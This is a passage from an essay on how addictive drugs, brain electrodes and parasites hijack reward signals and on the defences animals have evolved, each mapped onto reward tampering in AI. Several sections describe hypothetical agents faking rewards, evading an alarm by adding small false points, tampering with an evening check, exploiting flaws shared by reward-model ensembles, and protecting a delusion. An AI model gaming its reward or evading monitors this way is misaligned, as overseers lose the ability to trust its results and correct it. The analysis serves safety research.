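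The floor on the error also means that even a first-time user would not learn from a severe punishment straight after a dose, because the punishment could not push the error below D. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that this contradicts animal experiments, in which punishment deters new users and becomes less effective only after long use. In the paper's own model, which has several levels of control, an abstract level can learn early that the drug is bad, while lower levels slowly build up a preference for it that later controls behavior.

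### A body that counteracts the drug

The body resists drugs by working against their effects. Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974 that a strong feeling sets off an opposing process, which starts later, lasts longer and grows with repetition. If a dose produces 10 units of pleasure and the opposing process takes away 2, a new user feels 8 during the dose and −2 afterwards. If the opposing process grows to 8 after many doses, the user feels only 2 during the dose and −8 afterwards.

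This adaptation reduces the pleasure of the drug but not the incentive to take it. The new user's first dose raised their mood from 0 to 8. The experienced user who takes another dose while feeling bad goes from −8 to 2. Their pleasure is three-quarters lower, but their incentive is greater because the dose improves their mood by 10 points instead of 8.

The opposing process can also start before the drug arrives. In the alcohol experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, rats learned to warm themselves in response to a signal that came before each cooling dose. They write that after four days of the signal without alcohol, this response had weakened, and a new dose cooled the rats more than it had before those four days.

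Such learned tolerance can fail dangerously in an unfamiliar place. In 1982 Shepard Siegel and colleagues gave rats a very large dose of heroin. It killed 96% of those with no experience of the drug. Among rats that had built up tolerance, it killed 32% of those given it in the usual room and 64% of those given it in a different one. Their tolerance depended partly on the usual surroundings, which prompted the body to counteract the drug.

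George Koob and Michel Le Moal extended the idea of an opposing process to explain long-term addiction. If a user takes the next dose before the opposing process has faded, the opposing effects accumulate and the user's normal mood sinks. The body then maintains this lower set point, so the user needs the drug to feel as they once felt without it.

A computational version of this theory treats the set point as a reference point that the drug has pushed too high. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, keep Redish's error but subtract a baseline ρ from it:

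ρ = R̄ + κ

Here R̄ is the agent's average recent reward, a sensible standard of comparison. The extra term κ starts at zero, rises slowly with each dose towards a maximum, and falls slowly with each natural reward. Once the baseline is as high as the drug's dopamine surge, the drug's value stops growing. The model therefore reproduces blocking with cocaine and avoids Redish's infinite values.

The raised baseline also applies to everything else, so food, money and company all seem less rewarding. It also makes the agent impatient, because the baseline is subtracted at every step and longer waits therefore lose more points. Suppose an agent can have 1 point after one step or 10 points after five. With a baseline of 2, the options are worth 1 − 2 = −1 and 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, so the agent waits. If drug use raises the baseline to 4, they are worth 1 − 4 = −3 and 10 − 5 × 4 = −10, so the agent takes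 the single point.

Some evidence supports a shift of this kind. Dezfouli and colleagues cite experiments by Serge Ahmed and Koob in which rats with long access to cocaine needed progressively more stimulation to activate their reward system, while rats with limited access did not. It is unclear whether heavy drug use makes people impatient, impatient people use more drugs, or both.

Drugs can also satiate. Vladimir Tsibulsky and Andrew Norman found in 1999 that they could predict when a rat would press a lever for cocaine by assuming it wanted to keep the amount in its body above a certain level. The rat pressed again when the amount fell below that level, so smaller doses led to more frequent presses. Redish suggests that this describes animals that use a drug without being addicted to it. This satiation limits how much a rat takes in an hour, but not how many days it returns to the drug.

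### Wanting without liking

Reward has at least two parts, although the theories so far treat it as one quantity. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed this by watching the recognisable facial expressions rats make when they taste something pleasant or disgusting. Drugs that changed dopamine signalling changed how hard rats worked for a reward but did not change these expressions, while drugs that acted on the brain's opioid receptors did. Berridge and Robinson call the drive to get something "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking", and only liking belongs to the hedonic signal.

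According to their theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive to the drug and its cues. Wanting can then grow while liking stays the same or declines. That would explain why Heath's patients sometimes sought stimulation they did not especially enjoy. Redish notes that the learned value in his model corresponds more closely to wanting than to liking.

The distinction weakens the case for adaptation as a defence, because adaptation would have to reduce wanting and not just liking.

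Strong wanting is not always irresistible. Holton and Berridge (2014) cite a possibly invented remark in William James's *Principles of Psychology* by an alcoholic who claimed he couldn't resist walking in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. Most drug users respond to much weaker deterrents, and so do rats. Rats' preferences also depend on how they are tested. When each dose requires more presses than the last, rats work harder for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin. But in 2007 Magalie Lenoir, Ahmed and colleagues found that most rats took saccharin when they could choose between a lever for each. Redish argues that the results differ because habit governs the repeated pressing, deliberation governs the choice, and the two systems value cocaine differently. A minority of rats prefer cocaine in both tests.

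### How many become dependent

Most people who try an addictive drug do not become dependent on it. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler published the best-known estimates in 1994, from a survey of Americans aged 15 to 54. In 2004, Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues reported how many rats met three criteria after about three months of access to cocaine: they kept seeking the drug when it was unavailable, worked unusually hard for it and persisted despite shocks.

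| Users | Source of false reward | Share affected | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Stimulation of dopamine neurons | about 60% | Persisted despite shocks |
| Mice | Cocaine | 23% | Persisted despite shocks |
| Rats | Cocaine | 17% | Met all three criteria |
| People | Tobacco | 32% | Had ever been dependent |
| People | Heroin | 23% | Had ever been dependent |
| People | Cocaine | 17% | Had ever been dependent |
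| People | Alcohol | 15% | Had ever been dependent |
| People | Cannabis | 9% | Had ever been dependent |

The measures differ too much to compare species closely. The human figures also depend on price, law and custom, and on who chooses to try each drug. Some people in the survey would have become dependent after it.

These figures show that a false reward does not capture every animal with access to it. They do not show that relative, adaptive or satiating reward protects the others, since the mice that stopped when punished and those that persisted presumably had all three features. Competing rewards and the fear of punishment explain at least part of the resistance, because experimenters can increase or reduce drug use by changing them. An artificial agent would lack this protection if tampering brought no penalty and left it free to pursue everything else.

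### Whether natural selection had met drugs before

If drugs are new, animals' weak resistance to them is weak evidence of what selection can achieve. Randolph Nesse and Berridge argued in 1997 that pure drugs and direct ways of taking them, such as injection, are new in evolutionary terms, so selection has had too little time to respond. These drugs act on ancient emotional mechanisms and bypass the information processing that normally controls those mechanisms, so they falsely signal a gain in fitness.

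Roger Sullivan, Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein objected in 2008 that the most popular drugs are not new to humans and did not evolve to please. Nicotine and cocaine are toxins that evolved because they deter animals from eating the plants that make them. Human genes for the liver enzymes that break down such toxins show signs of continued selection, which suggests that our ancestors were regularly exposed to them. An animal with that history should find the toxins repellent, so their appeal to humans is a paradox. One explanation that Sullivan and colleagues consider is that humans evolved to exploit the toxins. Hagen and others have since suggested that nicotine may help by killing parasites.

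The two positions conflict more over drugs in leaves than over purified drugs. A person who chews coca leaves receives a small amount of cocaine slowly, along with a bitter taste, while a person who smokes crack receives a large amount within seconds. Long exposure to the leaves would not have prepared anyone for crack. But it does undermine the assumption that human reward evolved in a world without drugs, which the simplest version of the argument from novelty depends on.

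Electrodes are a clearer case than drugs because rats' ancestors never encountered them and so evolved no defences specifically against them. They show what happens when tampering reaches a reward signal that evolution has not protected against it. Plant toxins did exert selection pressure, and the defences that Sullivan and colleagues point to are enzymes that destroy the toxin before much of it can reach the brain.

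## Biological defences against outside manipulation of the brain

Like plants, some parasites produce chemicals that act on animal brains, and they change their host's behaviour in ways that help the parasite reproduce. One spiny-headed worm lives first in small shrimp-like crustaceans called gammarids and later in birds. Infected gammarids swim towards light and cling to objects at the water's surface, where birds easily catch them.

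In *Invisible Designers*, Del Giudice (2019) argues that parasites like this have shaped the brain. Host manipulation has evolved independently at least 20 times, and animals that resisted it would have left more offspring, so selection should have made brains hard to manipulate. Del Giudice describes four kinds of possible defence: restricted access to the brain, signals that take a lot of resources to fake, complex signals, and robustness once an attack has begun. These protect the brain's internal signals in general, not just reward, although dopamine is a common target.

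The manipulation is well documented in many small animals, but its effect on brain evolution is speculative. Almost every feature on Del Giudice's list has another use that could explain it, and Del Giudice presents the features as candidates for research.

### Restricted access

The blood-brain barrier is a layer of tightly joined cells that separates the brain from the blood. It keeps out many microbes, and it carries dopamine and several other signalling chemicals out of the brain but not into it. A parasite elsewhere in the body therefore gains little by releasing dopamine into the blood.

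The barrier cannot close completely, because the brain needs nutrients, hormones and immune cells. Parasites get in through weak spots, such as the openings for nerves, or by damaging the barrier. *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* mentions a fungus that makes the barrier leaky in the flies it manipulates. The barrier also has the drawback of keeping out many useful medicines.

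The AI equivalent is to run the reward program on a computer the agent cannot access. This prevents the can-collecting robot from editing its score. But the program still needs pictures from the robot's camera, so the robot could fool it by holding up a photograph of a can.

### Expensive and toxic signals

An animal can make a signal harder to fake by requiring more of it to trigger a response, for example by having fewer receptors. If a response takes 1,000 units of a hormone instead of 10, the animal uses slightly more energy, but a microbe may be unable to make enough.

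A signalling chemical can also be toxic to whatever makes it. Dopamine easily turns into compounds that damage proteins and DNA, and several of the brain's other signalling chemicals kill microbes. The standard explanation is that they protect the brain from infection as well as carrying signals. Del Giudice suggests that selection may have favoured them as signals because parasites could not safely produce them.

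This defence also burdens the host, since dopamine puts stress on the neurons that make it. It may also be obsolete, because most known parasites make the host produce the chemical instead of producing it themselves. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, for example, releases an enzyme that helps infected neurons make more dopamine. If parasites switched to such methods long ago, signals that are hard to produce are now wasteful, and natural selection should have removed them unless other functions had come to depend on them.

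Software can make rewards hard to forge by attaching a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Signing takes little computation, and forging a signature is practically impossible, even if the forger is much larger than the signer. But an agent can still copy toxoplasma's method and get the real reward program to issue a false reward. For example, the program would sign the point for the photographed can just as it signs valid ones.

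### Complex signals

Some signals work only in combination. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, serotonin and a second chemical jointly control egg-laying, so a parasite would have to supply both. Other signals depend on timing. Pulses of one brain hormone stimulate the release of sex hormones, while a constant level suppresses it, so microbes would have to release the hormone together and at the right rhythm.

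Individual variation could make a code even harder to break. If every host used a slightly different version, a parasite adapted to one host would be less well adapted to the next. Del Giudice calls this idea clearly speculative. It would also be hard to test, because useful variation would look much like ordinary developmental errors.

Pulses have other advantages, such as resistance to noise, so they may not have evolved as a defence. Complexity also gives a system new ways to fail, and random variation can harm the animal.

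In *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution*, Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012) model how complexity slows an attacker down. They developed the model for the immune system, and Del Giudice applies it to the brain. The host controls its responses with internal signals, and a parasite can raise, lower or leave each one alone. The parasite can produce any signal but has no information about what the signals do. Its lineage adapts only through mutation and selection.

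Suppose a parasite can manipulate its host by changing two signals in the host's brain. In a simple control system, lowering the first signal helps the parasite a little and then raising the second helps it more, so selection can favour one mutation after the other. In a complex system, either change alone harms the parasite and only the two together help, so a lineage with the first mutation tends to die out before it acquires the second.

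A later version, *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control* (2012), extends this to n signals. The parasite benefits only if it changes all n, and a parasite that has changed only some of them leaves λ offspring on average, where λ is less than 1. Its line must survive for long enough to collect the remaining mutations, and the chance of surviving each further generation is roughly λ. The expected wait therefore grows at least as fast as

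(1/λ)ⁿ

up to constant factors. If λ is 0.5, each extra signal roughly doubles the wait, so going from 2 signals to 12 makes it about 1,000 times longer. The host's work grows much more slowly. Its longest rule takes 2n − 1 logical operations, which is 3 for two signals and 23 for twelve.

Chastain and colleagues point out that the signals controlling the immune system are very similar in mice and humans, while other immune genes have evolved quickly. This would make sense if pathogens had rarely evolved to exploit the control signals and so had not forced them to change. But genes also change slowly when many functions depend on them, so the similarity is weak evidence that pathogens rarely exploited these signals.

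Chastain and colleagues note, however, that an extremely large population of attackers can break the complex system faster than the simple one if failed attempts do them little harm. Language model training has some of these features. The model produces a huge number of answers, and a failed exploit often receives no less reward than an honest mistake.

The model does not apply to an agent that can read its reward program, because the agent has the information that the parasite lacks. It can work out which 12 signals to change and plan all the changes together. This takes about 12 times as much work as changing one signal, rather than an exponentially longer search.

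### Redundancy, feedback and alarms

Robust systems keep working during an attack. *C. elegans* has three types of neuron that help it avoid heat, and it can still avoid heat after losing one type. Feedback also makes a system robust. If a parasite raises the level of a chemical, the body can make less of it or become less sensitive to it, as it does in drug tolerance.

Del Giudice suggests that the brain might also detect an attack. It could treat an unusually large or sudden correction by a feedback system as a warning sign, then rely less on the affected signal and more on others. Nobody has yet identified a mechanism of this kind that evolved specifically against parasites.

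Strong feedback makes an animal less adaptable and can make it unstable when conditions change quickly. Redundant systems are harder to coordinate, and an alarm can go off by mistake or become a target itself. If nearly every member of a species carries a parasite that raises serotonin, the species may also evolve to compensate in advance by making less serotonin, but then an uninfected animal will have too little.

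Drugs provide some evidence against the theory. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working Because A Liver Fluke Tried To Turn…* (2019) argues that amphetamines raise dopamine, and antipsychotics lower it, too reliably for a system with strong defences. Steroid drugs likewise suppress the immune system with little resistance. Where the body does resist a drug, ordinary regulation may be enough to explain it, since almost every bodily system corrects deviations whatever their cause.

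An engineer could install an alarm that stops the can-collecting robot if its score jumps from 50 points a day to 4,000. The robot could avoid the alarm by adding a few false points each day. Uesato and colleagues' agent similarly learned to evade a detector whose output was part of the agent's reward. If an alarm only notifies the engineer, training does not directly favour evasion, though an agent that plans ahead may still evade the alarm to avoid being stopped.

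### What serotonin does in crustaceans and dopamine in rats

The most direct evidence for complex defences in larger animals comes from attempts to imitate parasites with a single chemical. Perrot-Minnot and colleagues (2014), in *Multidimensionality in host manipulation mimicked by serotonin injection*, injected serotonin into uninfected gammarids and measured six traits, including activity, attraction to light and use of shelter. Serotonin alone reproduced the general pattern of infection, in that traits that changed a lot in infected animals also tended to change a lot after the injection.

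Rats infected with the parasite Toxoplasma lose their fear of the smell of cats, explore more and show less anxiety on some measures. The parasite appears to raise dopamine, but uninfected rats given L-DOPA, a drug the brain converts into dopamine, became more anxious and explored less. Del Giudice takes this as a sign that rats use a more complex code, which a change in dopamine alone cannot imitate.

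However, the comparison is incomplete. Del Giudice draws on Adamo's 2013 review, *Parasites: evolution's neurobiologists*, which states that nobody had tested whether L-DOPA changes rats' attraction to cat urine. The claim that extra dopamine makes rats avoid cats is therefore inferred from their general anxiety.

Newer research suggests a larger role for dopamine. In *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) infected rats with parasites engineered to make normal, medium or high amounts of the dopamine-related enzyme. The more enzyme the parasites made, the more time the rats spent near cat urine. But even the high-enzyme parasites had a weaker effect than unmodified ones, possibly because genetic engineering had made them less healthy. The engineered parasites also did everything else that toxoplasma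 does to a brain, so the study suggests that dopamine contributes to the effect but doesn't show that dopamine alone is enough to cause it.

Toxoplasma may not manipulate its host's behaviour precisely. Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, found that infected mice also lost their fear of foxes and rats, in which the parasite cannot reproduce sexually. Behaviour changed more in mice with more brain cysts, which suggests that general inflammation was responsible. The infection makes mice sicker than rats, so the result may not apply to rats. If it does, the failure of L-DOPA is weak evidence of how well a rat's brain protects its signals.

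Del Giudice also notes that nobody has documented complex behavioural manipulation in large warm-blooded animals, perhaps because their brains can "outcompute" a tiny parasite. The lack of documented cases fits the theory, but parasites would also gain little by steering people towards predators, since few predators eat humans today. Rabies is harder to fit with the theory, because a very small virus produces a coordinated set of behaviours even in humans.

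### The body's later check

Animals also have a defence against misleading food and drink, and the evidence for this one is much stronger. Taste and swallowing give a quick estimate of what a meal will do for the body. Signals from the gut and blood later confirm or cancel that estimate.

Thirst shows both stages. Certain neurons in a mouse's brain are active when it needs water. In 2016 Christopher Zimmerman, Zachary Knight and colleagues reported that drinking quietened these neurons within about a minute, well before the water could rehydrate the blood. In 2019 they reported that drinking salty water, which makes dehydration worse, also quietened the neurons at first, but their activity soon returned as the gut detected the salt.

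Hunger works in a similar way. Zhenwei Su, Amber Alhadeff and Nicholas Betley found in 2017 that the sight and smell of food briefly quietened hunger neurons in mice, but only calories kept them quiet, and the reduction was proportional to the calories received. After a single experience with a nutritious food, its sensory cues alone produced a stronger early response, so the brain had used the later calorie signal to adjust its response to the cues.

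In sham feeding, researchers fit a rat with a tube that drains food from its stomach, so that it tastes and swallows but absorbs very little. This removes the late check. In 1974 James Gibbs, Gerard Smith and colleagues found that hungry rats with this tube kept eating without the usual signs of fullness. John Davis and Smith later showed that rats' sham meals grew over the first few sessions. At first the rats still took taste as a sign that they would soon be full, but they unlearned this when fullness did not follow.

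The late check can also change which food an animal prefers. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues gave mice a bottle of sugar water and a bottle of artificially sweetened water. The mice drank similar amounts of both at first, but within two days they drank almost only the sugar water. When the researchers silenced a pathway that carries sugar signals from the gut to the brain, the preference did not develop.

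James Grove, Knight and colleagues showed in 2022 that dopamine neurons help mice learn which fluids rehydrate them. Some of these neurons respond to changes in the body's water balance tens of minutes after a drink. Mice learned to prefer whichever of two fluids rehydrated them better, but not if the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after they drank.

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, this learning limits the false reward from saccharin. If a hungry animal initially expects each sip to supply 5 units of energy, and signals from the gut lower that estimate by 20% after each sip, successive sips give rewards of 5, 4, 3.2 and so on. After the first sip, an animal that can have a real meal worth 5 will prefer the meal.

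The gut's late check is also open to tampering. When Tan and colleagues artificially activated the gut-to-brain circuit, mice came to prefer a drink they had previously liked less. Olds's electrodes bypassed both taste and the gut.

A designer could give the can-collecting robot a late check by weighing its bin every evening. Showing the camera a photograph of a can adds no weight to the bin, so the scales would expose the trick. To pass both checks, the robot would also have to put something heavy in the bin.

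If the evening result enters the reward as a later penalty, it hardly deters the robot from faking a can. With a discount factor of 0.99 a minute, a penalty of 1 point eight hours later counts for only 0.008 points now. Delaying the learning update until the evening and replacing the false point with the correct one works better. Even then, a robot that plans a whole day ahead has an incentive to tamper with the scales. Decoupled approval removes that incentive, but it gives up the information that arrives later.

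### Several reward models at once

The closest AI counterpart to redundant and combined signals is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same answer. The designer can train the language model on the lowest score, so an exploit works only if every reward model wrongly gives it a high score.

An ensemble's protection depends on whether its reward models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models overrates 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, all five overrate only 1 bad answer in 100,000. Now suppose all five overrate the same 2% of bad answers because they share a flaw, such as favouring confident language. The ensemble still cuts the rate from 10% to about 2%, but a model that tries 100 different bad answers has an 87% chance of producing at least one that all five overrate. Training then reinforces the answers that exploit the shared flaw.

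In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Thomas Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they picked the best of many answers, combining the smaller models' scores cautiously almost eliminated the usual fall in true quality, as judged by the larger model. In reinforcement learning, combining the scores reduced the fall, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model removed most of what remained.

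Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. Reward models that were equally accurate on ordinary test data gave very different scores once a language model had trained against one of them. Ensembles helped, especially when their members differed from the first stage of training, on general text, and not just in the later stage, on human preferences. But some exploits still worked because every member had the same bias. For example, the trained models learned to format their answers as lists whether or not a list was useful.

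Ensembles also take more computing power. In 2024 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues reduced the computation needed by averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single model. A language model trained with the averaged model beat one trained with an ordinary reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. This is evidence that averaging improves answers, but it doesn't show that the averaged model resists deliberate tampering.

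Later research has looked for mistakes that reward models share. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. Using several of the best available models as judges may therefore give less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

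Disagreement between reward models can also help to repair them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Alexander Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to find poor answers that a reward model scored highly. They used disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, among other evidence, to identify suspicious answers. Adding these answers to the reward model's training data made later training more stable. The method resembles an arms race between parasite and host, except that the designer controls both sides and can run many rounds before anyone uses the system.

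Tian and colleagues' second evaluator (2026) also removed only part of the problem. If the agent can overwrite the final result, it doesn't need to deceive any evaluator, so neither an ensemble nor a second evaluator protects against direct tampering.

### When the attacker is the agent itself

A parasite's interests conflict with its host's, so the host gains by detecting the parasite's false signals, and selection favours hosts that do. An agent that tampers with its own reward may instead gain from the false signal and help to protect it, as Ring and Orseau's agent protects its delusion box. The defences Del Giudice describes therefore apply more directly when a third party attacks an AI system, for example by submitting false ratings to influence its training.

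Parasites are also usually far smaller than their hosts, and their lineages adapt over generations. An AI agent can change its approach within a single task, use what it has read about security, and test a plan before carrying it out. If it is more capable than its overseer, Del Giudice's argument from size applies in reverse, because the overseer is then the one with too little computing capacity. However, designers can replace a failed defence without waiting for a new one to evolve, as a host species must.

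The jewel wasp is not much smaller than the cockroach it attacks, so it can make enough dopamine or a similar substance to affect the cockroach. It also stings directly into the brain, bypassing the blood-brain barrier. According to Del Giudice, the cockroach then grooms itself for about half an hour, becomes sluggish, and follows the wasp to the nest, where the wasp's larva will eat it.

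## Natural selection as a check on the reward signal

Natural selection should work against animals that exploit their own reward signals, as well as those that parasites can exploit. A cockroach that has followed a jewel wasp to its nest will have no more offspring, and an animal that neglects food and mates for an easier pleasure will have fewer offspring than its rivals.

Natural selection acts on the reward signal from outside the animal, whereas satiation, relative reward and the gut's late check on food are all parts of the animal. Selection works through the number of descendants, which an animal cannot raise just by feeling good.

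### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises. Individuals differ in how easily they can get reward without doing anything that helps them survive or reproduce. Their offspring tend to inherit these differences. Those who get more of their reward this way leave fewer offspring. If all three are true, the traits that make such reward easy to get become rarer with each generation.

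Suppose half of a population carries a trait that makes some harmful pleasure hard to resist, and carriers leave 10% fewer offspring than everyone else. At first there is one carrier for every non-carrier. Each generation multiplies this ratio by 0.9, so after n generations it is

0.9ⁿ

After 44 generations the ratio is just under 0.01, so carriers make up about 1% of the population. At 25 years a generation, that takes people about 1,100 years. Mice that breed every three months need 11 years.

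This assumes that every carrier encounters the temptation. If only one in ten does, the average loss is 1% and the same decline takes about 460 generations. If the temptation is absent from the environment, carriers lose nothing, so selection doesn't remove the trait, however destructive it would be if the temptation appeared. This is why animals are so poorly prepared for electrodes and purified drugs.

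Selection also never removes the trait completely, because mutation keeps producing new carriers. If one birth in 10,000 adds a new carrier, the trait settles at about 0.1% of the population.

Tomasik (2014) applies the argument to drugs, reasoning that if a drug is common enough where an animal lives, selection will eventually favour animals that do not find it very rewarding. Alcohol may be an example. Many people in East Asia carry a gene variant that speeds up the conversion of alcohol into a toxic by-product, and carriers have a lower risk of alcoholism. In 2010 Yi Peng and colleagues dated the variant's spread to between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago, around the time people there began to grow rice, which they could ferment. The timing fits Tomasik's argument, but the variant may have spread because of some other benefit.

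Tomasik also suggests that animals would rarely cheat even without selection against it, because most do not know how to fake their rewards. An animal running from a predator cannot decide to believe that it is relaxing on a beach, because its planning does not directly control its beliefs. If this is the main reason animals rarely deceive themselves, the rarity is weak evidence that selection suppresses self-deception, and cleverer animals should cheat more. People fit that prediction, since they refine drugs and build brain stimulators.

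The argument also does not predict which defence will evolve. Boredom, a bitter taste, a liver enzyme or being unable to reach the false reward would each be enough. So even if selection removes animals that cheat, that would not show that relative or adaptive reward evolved to prevent cheating.

### A slow process that corrects a fast one

The writer Gwern generalizes the argument in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* to the many systems that learn at two levels. A slow outer process selects based on results that are very hard to fake, such as death or bankruptcy, while a fast inner process learns from a richer signal that may be wrong.

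The outer process provides too little feedback to work on its own. A firm whose only feedback was whether it had gone bankrupt would get one yes-or-no answer after millions of decisions, and it couldn't tell which of them mattered. Internal targets give the firm feedback within days, but they can reward the wrong things. If they do this for long enough, the firm fails and competitors with better targets take its customers.

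DeepMind trained agents in this way to play capture the flag, a team game. Each of 30 agents learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could have earned many of these rewards while its team lost. But the program replaced agents that did badly in matches with mutated copies of better ones, and the copies inherited the better agents' internal rewards. Rewards that led to losing play therefore tended to disappear along with the agents that had them.

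Gwern suggests that pain brings some of this outer check into a single lifetime. The surgeon Paul Brand spent years trying to build an artificial pain system for people who had lost the sense of pain through leprosy or diabetes. His gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer of danger, but patients ignored the warnings. When the devices gave electric shocks, patients switched them off, did the dangerous thing, and switched them on again. They tampered with an artificial reward signal even though they knew it was there to protect them. People can't switch off natural pain in this way, and those who cannot feel it suffer serious and sometimes fatal injuries.

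Natural selection removes a faulty reward signal only when animals die or fail to breed because of it. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller puts the number of such failures over 540 million years in the quadrillions. Animals alive today descend from those that avoided these failures, so looking only at them makes selection seem more reliable than it was. Miller concludes that people should be very careful to get AI right in the first few attempts.

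Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that natural selection solves every problem through a huge amount of trial and error, whether or not an engineer would find the problem hard. The number of failures therefore doesn't show how hard it is to design a good reward. Byrnes's reply doesn't refute Miller's point about survivors, because if a developer has only one attempt, the success of the surviving animals offers little reassurance.

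### Contraception and modern diets

Contraception lets people enjoy sex without having children, and modern food lets them enjoy far more sugar and fat than they need. Tomasik lists both, along with films and video games, as ways society as a whole is moving towards faking its rewards. If natural selection is a good check on the reward signal, it should have stopped this.

Lack of time is the obvious explanation for why natural selection hasn't countered contraception. The pill went on sale in 1960, fewer than three generations ago. In three generations, a trait that reduced the number of offspring by 10% would fall from 50% of the population to only 42%.

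Even with more time for selection to act, sex might remain just as rewarding. Selection favours any trait that leads to more surviving children, and a stronger wish to have children would do that as effectively as a dislike of contraception. This wish mattered less when sexual desire alone usually led to children.

Diet is a harder case, because overeating can damage health without greatly reducing the number of children a person has. Heart disease and type 2 diabetes mostly develop after people have had their children. There is some selection against overeating, because obesity can lower fertility and grandparents who die early can't help raise their grandchildren. But an appetite that shortens a person's life by ten years might have almost no effect on how many descendants they leave, and could then persist indefinitely. Natural selection protects health and happiness only as far as they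 affect fitness.

### Simulations in which the reward evolves

In 1992 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman published a simulation in which no programmer specifies what is rewarding. Agents live on a grid with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. According to *GAs in Scientific Models*, an agent with enough stored energy either clones itself, with mutations, or mates with a neighbour.

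Each agent has two small neural networks. It inherits an evaluation network, which rates its situation and stays fixed for life. It also inherits the starting settings of an action network, which chooses its moves and learns from reward. The reward is positive if the rating has risen since the previous step and negative if it has fallen. An agent whose evaluation network gives carnivores a high rating learns to approach them, and probably dies before it can pass that network on.

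Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together kept populations alive better than either did alone. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) criticised the original study for leaving out many settings and all statistical tests, and rebuilt it. They ran each type of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps per run.

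| Type of population | Average steps until the last agent died |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Learning and evolution together did best again, but only by about 60 steps over learning alone, and evolution alone did slightly worse than random movement. Selection has little time to act in a run of 2,000 steps. In 12% of the runs with both, some agents were still alive at the end, so the true average for the combination is higher than the measured one. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tested agents that use short lists of rules instead of neural networks, and evolution added about 128 steps for those agents.

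Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far beyond their normal time limit and found a weakness in the check, which they called shielding. If agents are born with an action network that already makes them flee from carnivores, they survive whether their evaluation network rates carnivores as good or bad. Mutations can then spoil the rating without reducing the number of offspring, because the inborn behaviour shields the reward from selection. If conditions later change and the agents have to learn again, they will learn the wrong behaviour from the spoiled rating. The population in this long run eventually died out.

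Natural selection keeps a reward signal accurate only while the signal affects behaviour. A similar problem could affect an AI model that already behaves well because of earlier training. Its good behaviour would hide a faulty reward function until further training gave that function more influence.

An incomplete reward can also undo what evolution has achieved. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) let simulated agents decide when to mate. Agents that learned from a reward for energy alone lost interest in mating, so learning worked against evolution. The researchers, rather than selection, fixed this by adding an always-positive reward for mating, which they compared to an orgasm.

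### Parents that pass on changed rewards

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, gave a simulated population a harmful reward to see whether the population could get rid of it. The creatures live in a 3D world where they have to find food and mates. At the start, each offspring earns its parents a reward of 1, and picking up a coin earns 0.3. Coins are useless, and collecting them takes time. The creatures still fed and bred with up to 30 coins every ten seconds, but every population died out with 50 or more.

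Bailey's method, RULE, changes rewards between generations. When a creature becomes a mother, the program compares the reward the creature has collected from each source with the amount expected by that age. If a mother has earned more from coins than expected, its offspring inherit a slightly higher reward for coins, and if it has earned less, they inherit a slightly lower one.

The method ignores whether coins are useful, so on its own it could make families of coin collectors more and more keen on coins. This happened in some families early in the experiment. But those families had fewer offspring, and in the populations that survived, the reward for a coin fell from 0.3 to 0.03 or 0.04. The remaining creatures still picked up nearby coins, but no longer gave up food or mates for them.

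In the main experiment, the supply of coins started at 10 every ten seconds and kept rising. After 10,000 seconds, it had reached 107 at the slower rate of increase and 150 at the faster one.

| What could change | Populations that survived, slower rise | Populations that survived, faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Genes | 0% | 0% |
| Learned behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| Learned behaviour and genes | 0% | 0% |
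| Learned behaviour and rewards | 80% | 83% |
| Learned behaviour, rewards and genes | 75% | 0% |

Bailey ran 10 or 12 populations under each condition. Learning with fixed rewards delayed extinction but never prevented it, because the creatures only became better at earning the wrong reward. Genetic changes did not help either, because selection can repair a reward only if individuals differ in that reward, and the genes controlled traits such as body size and lifespan but not the rewards.

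The last row shows that the check can be too slow. When the genes could change too, every population facing the faster rise died out. Bailey suspects that harmful combinations of genes reduced the population before the rewards had adjusted. Each death then left more coins for every remaining creature, which made matters worse.

Bailey also replaced the coins with "poisons" that drained energy and made reproduction less likely. With a weaker poison and a slower rise, 75% of populations survived, but none survived with a stronger poison and a faster rise. Because both strength and speed differed, the results do not show which mattered more.

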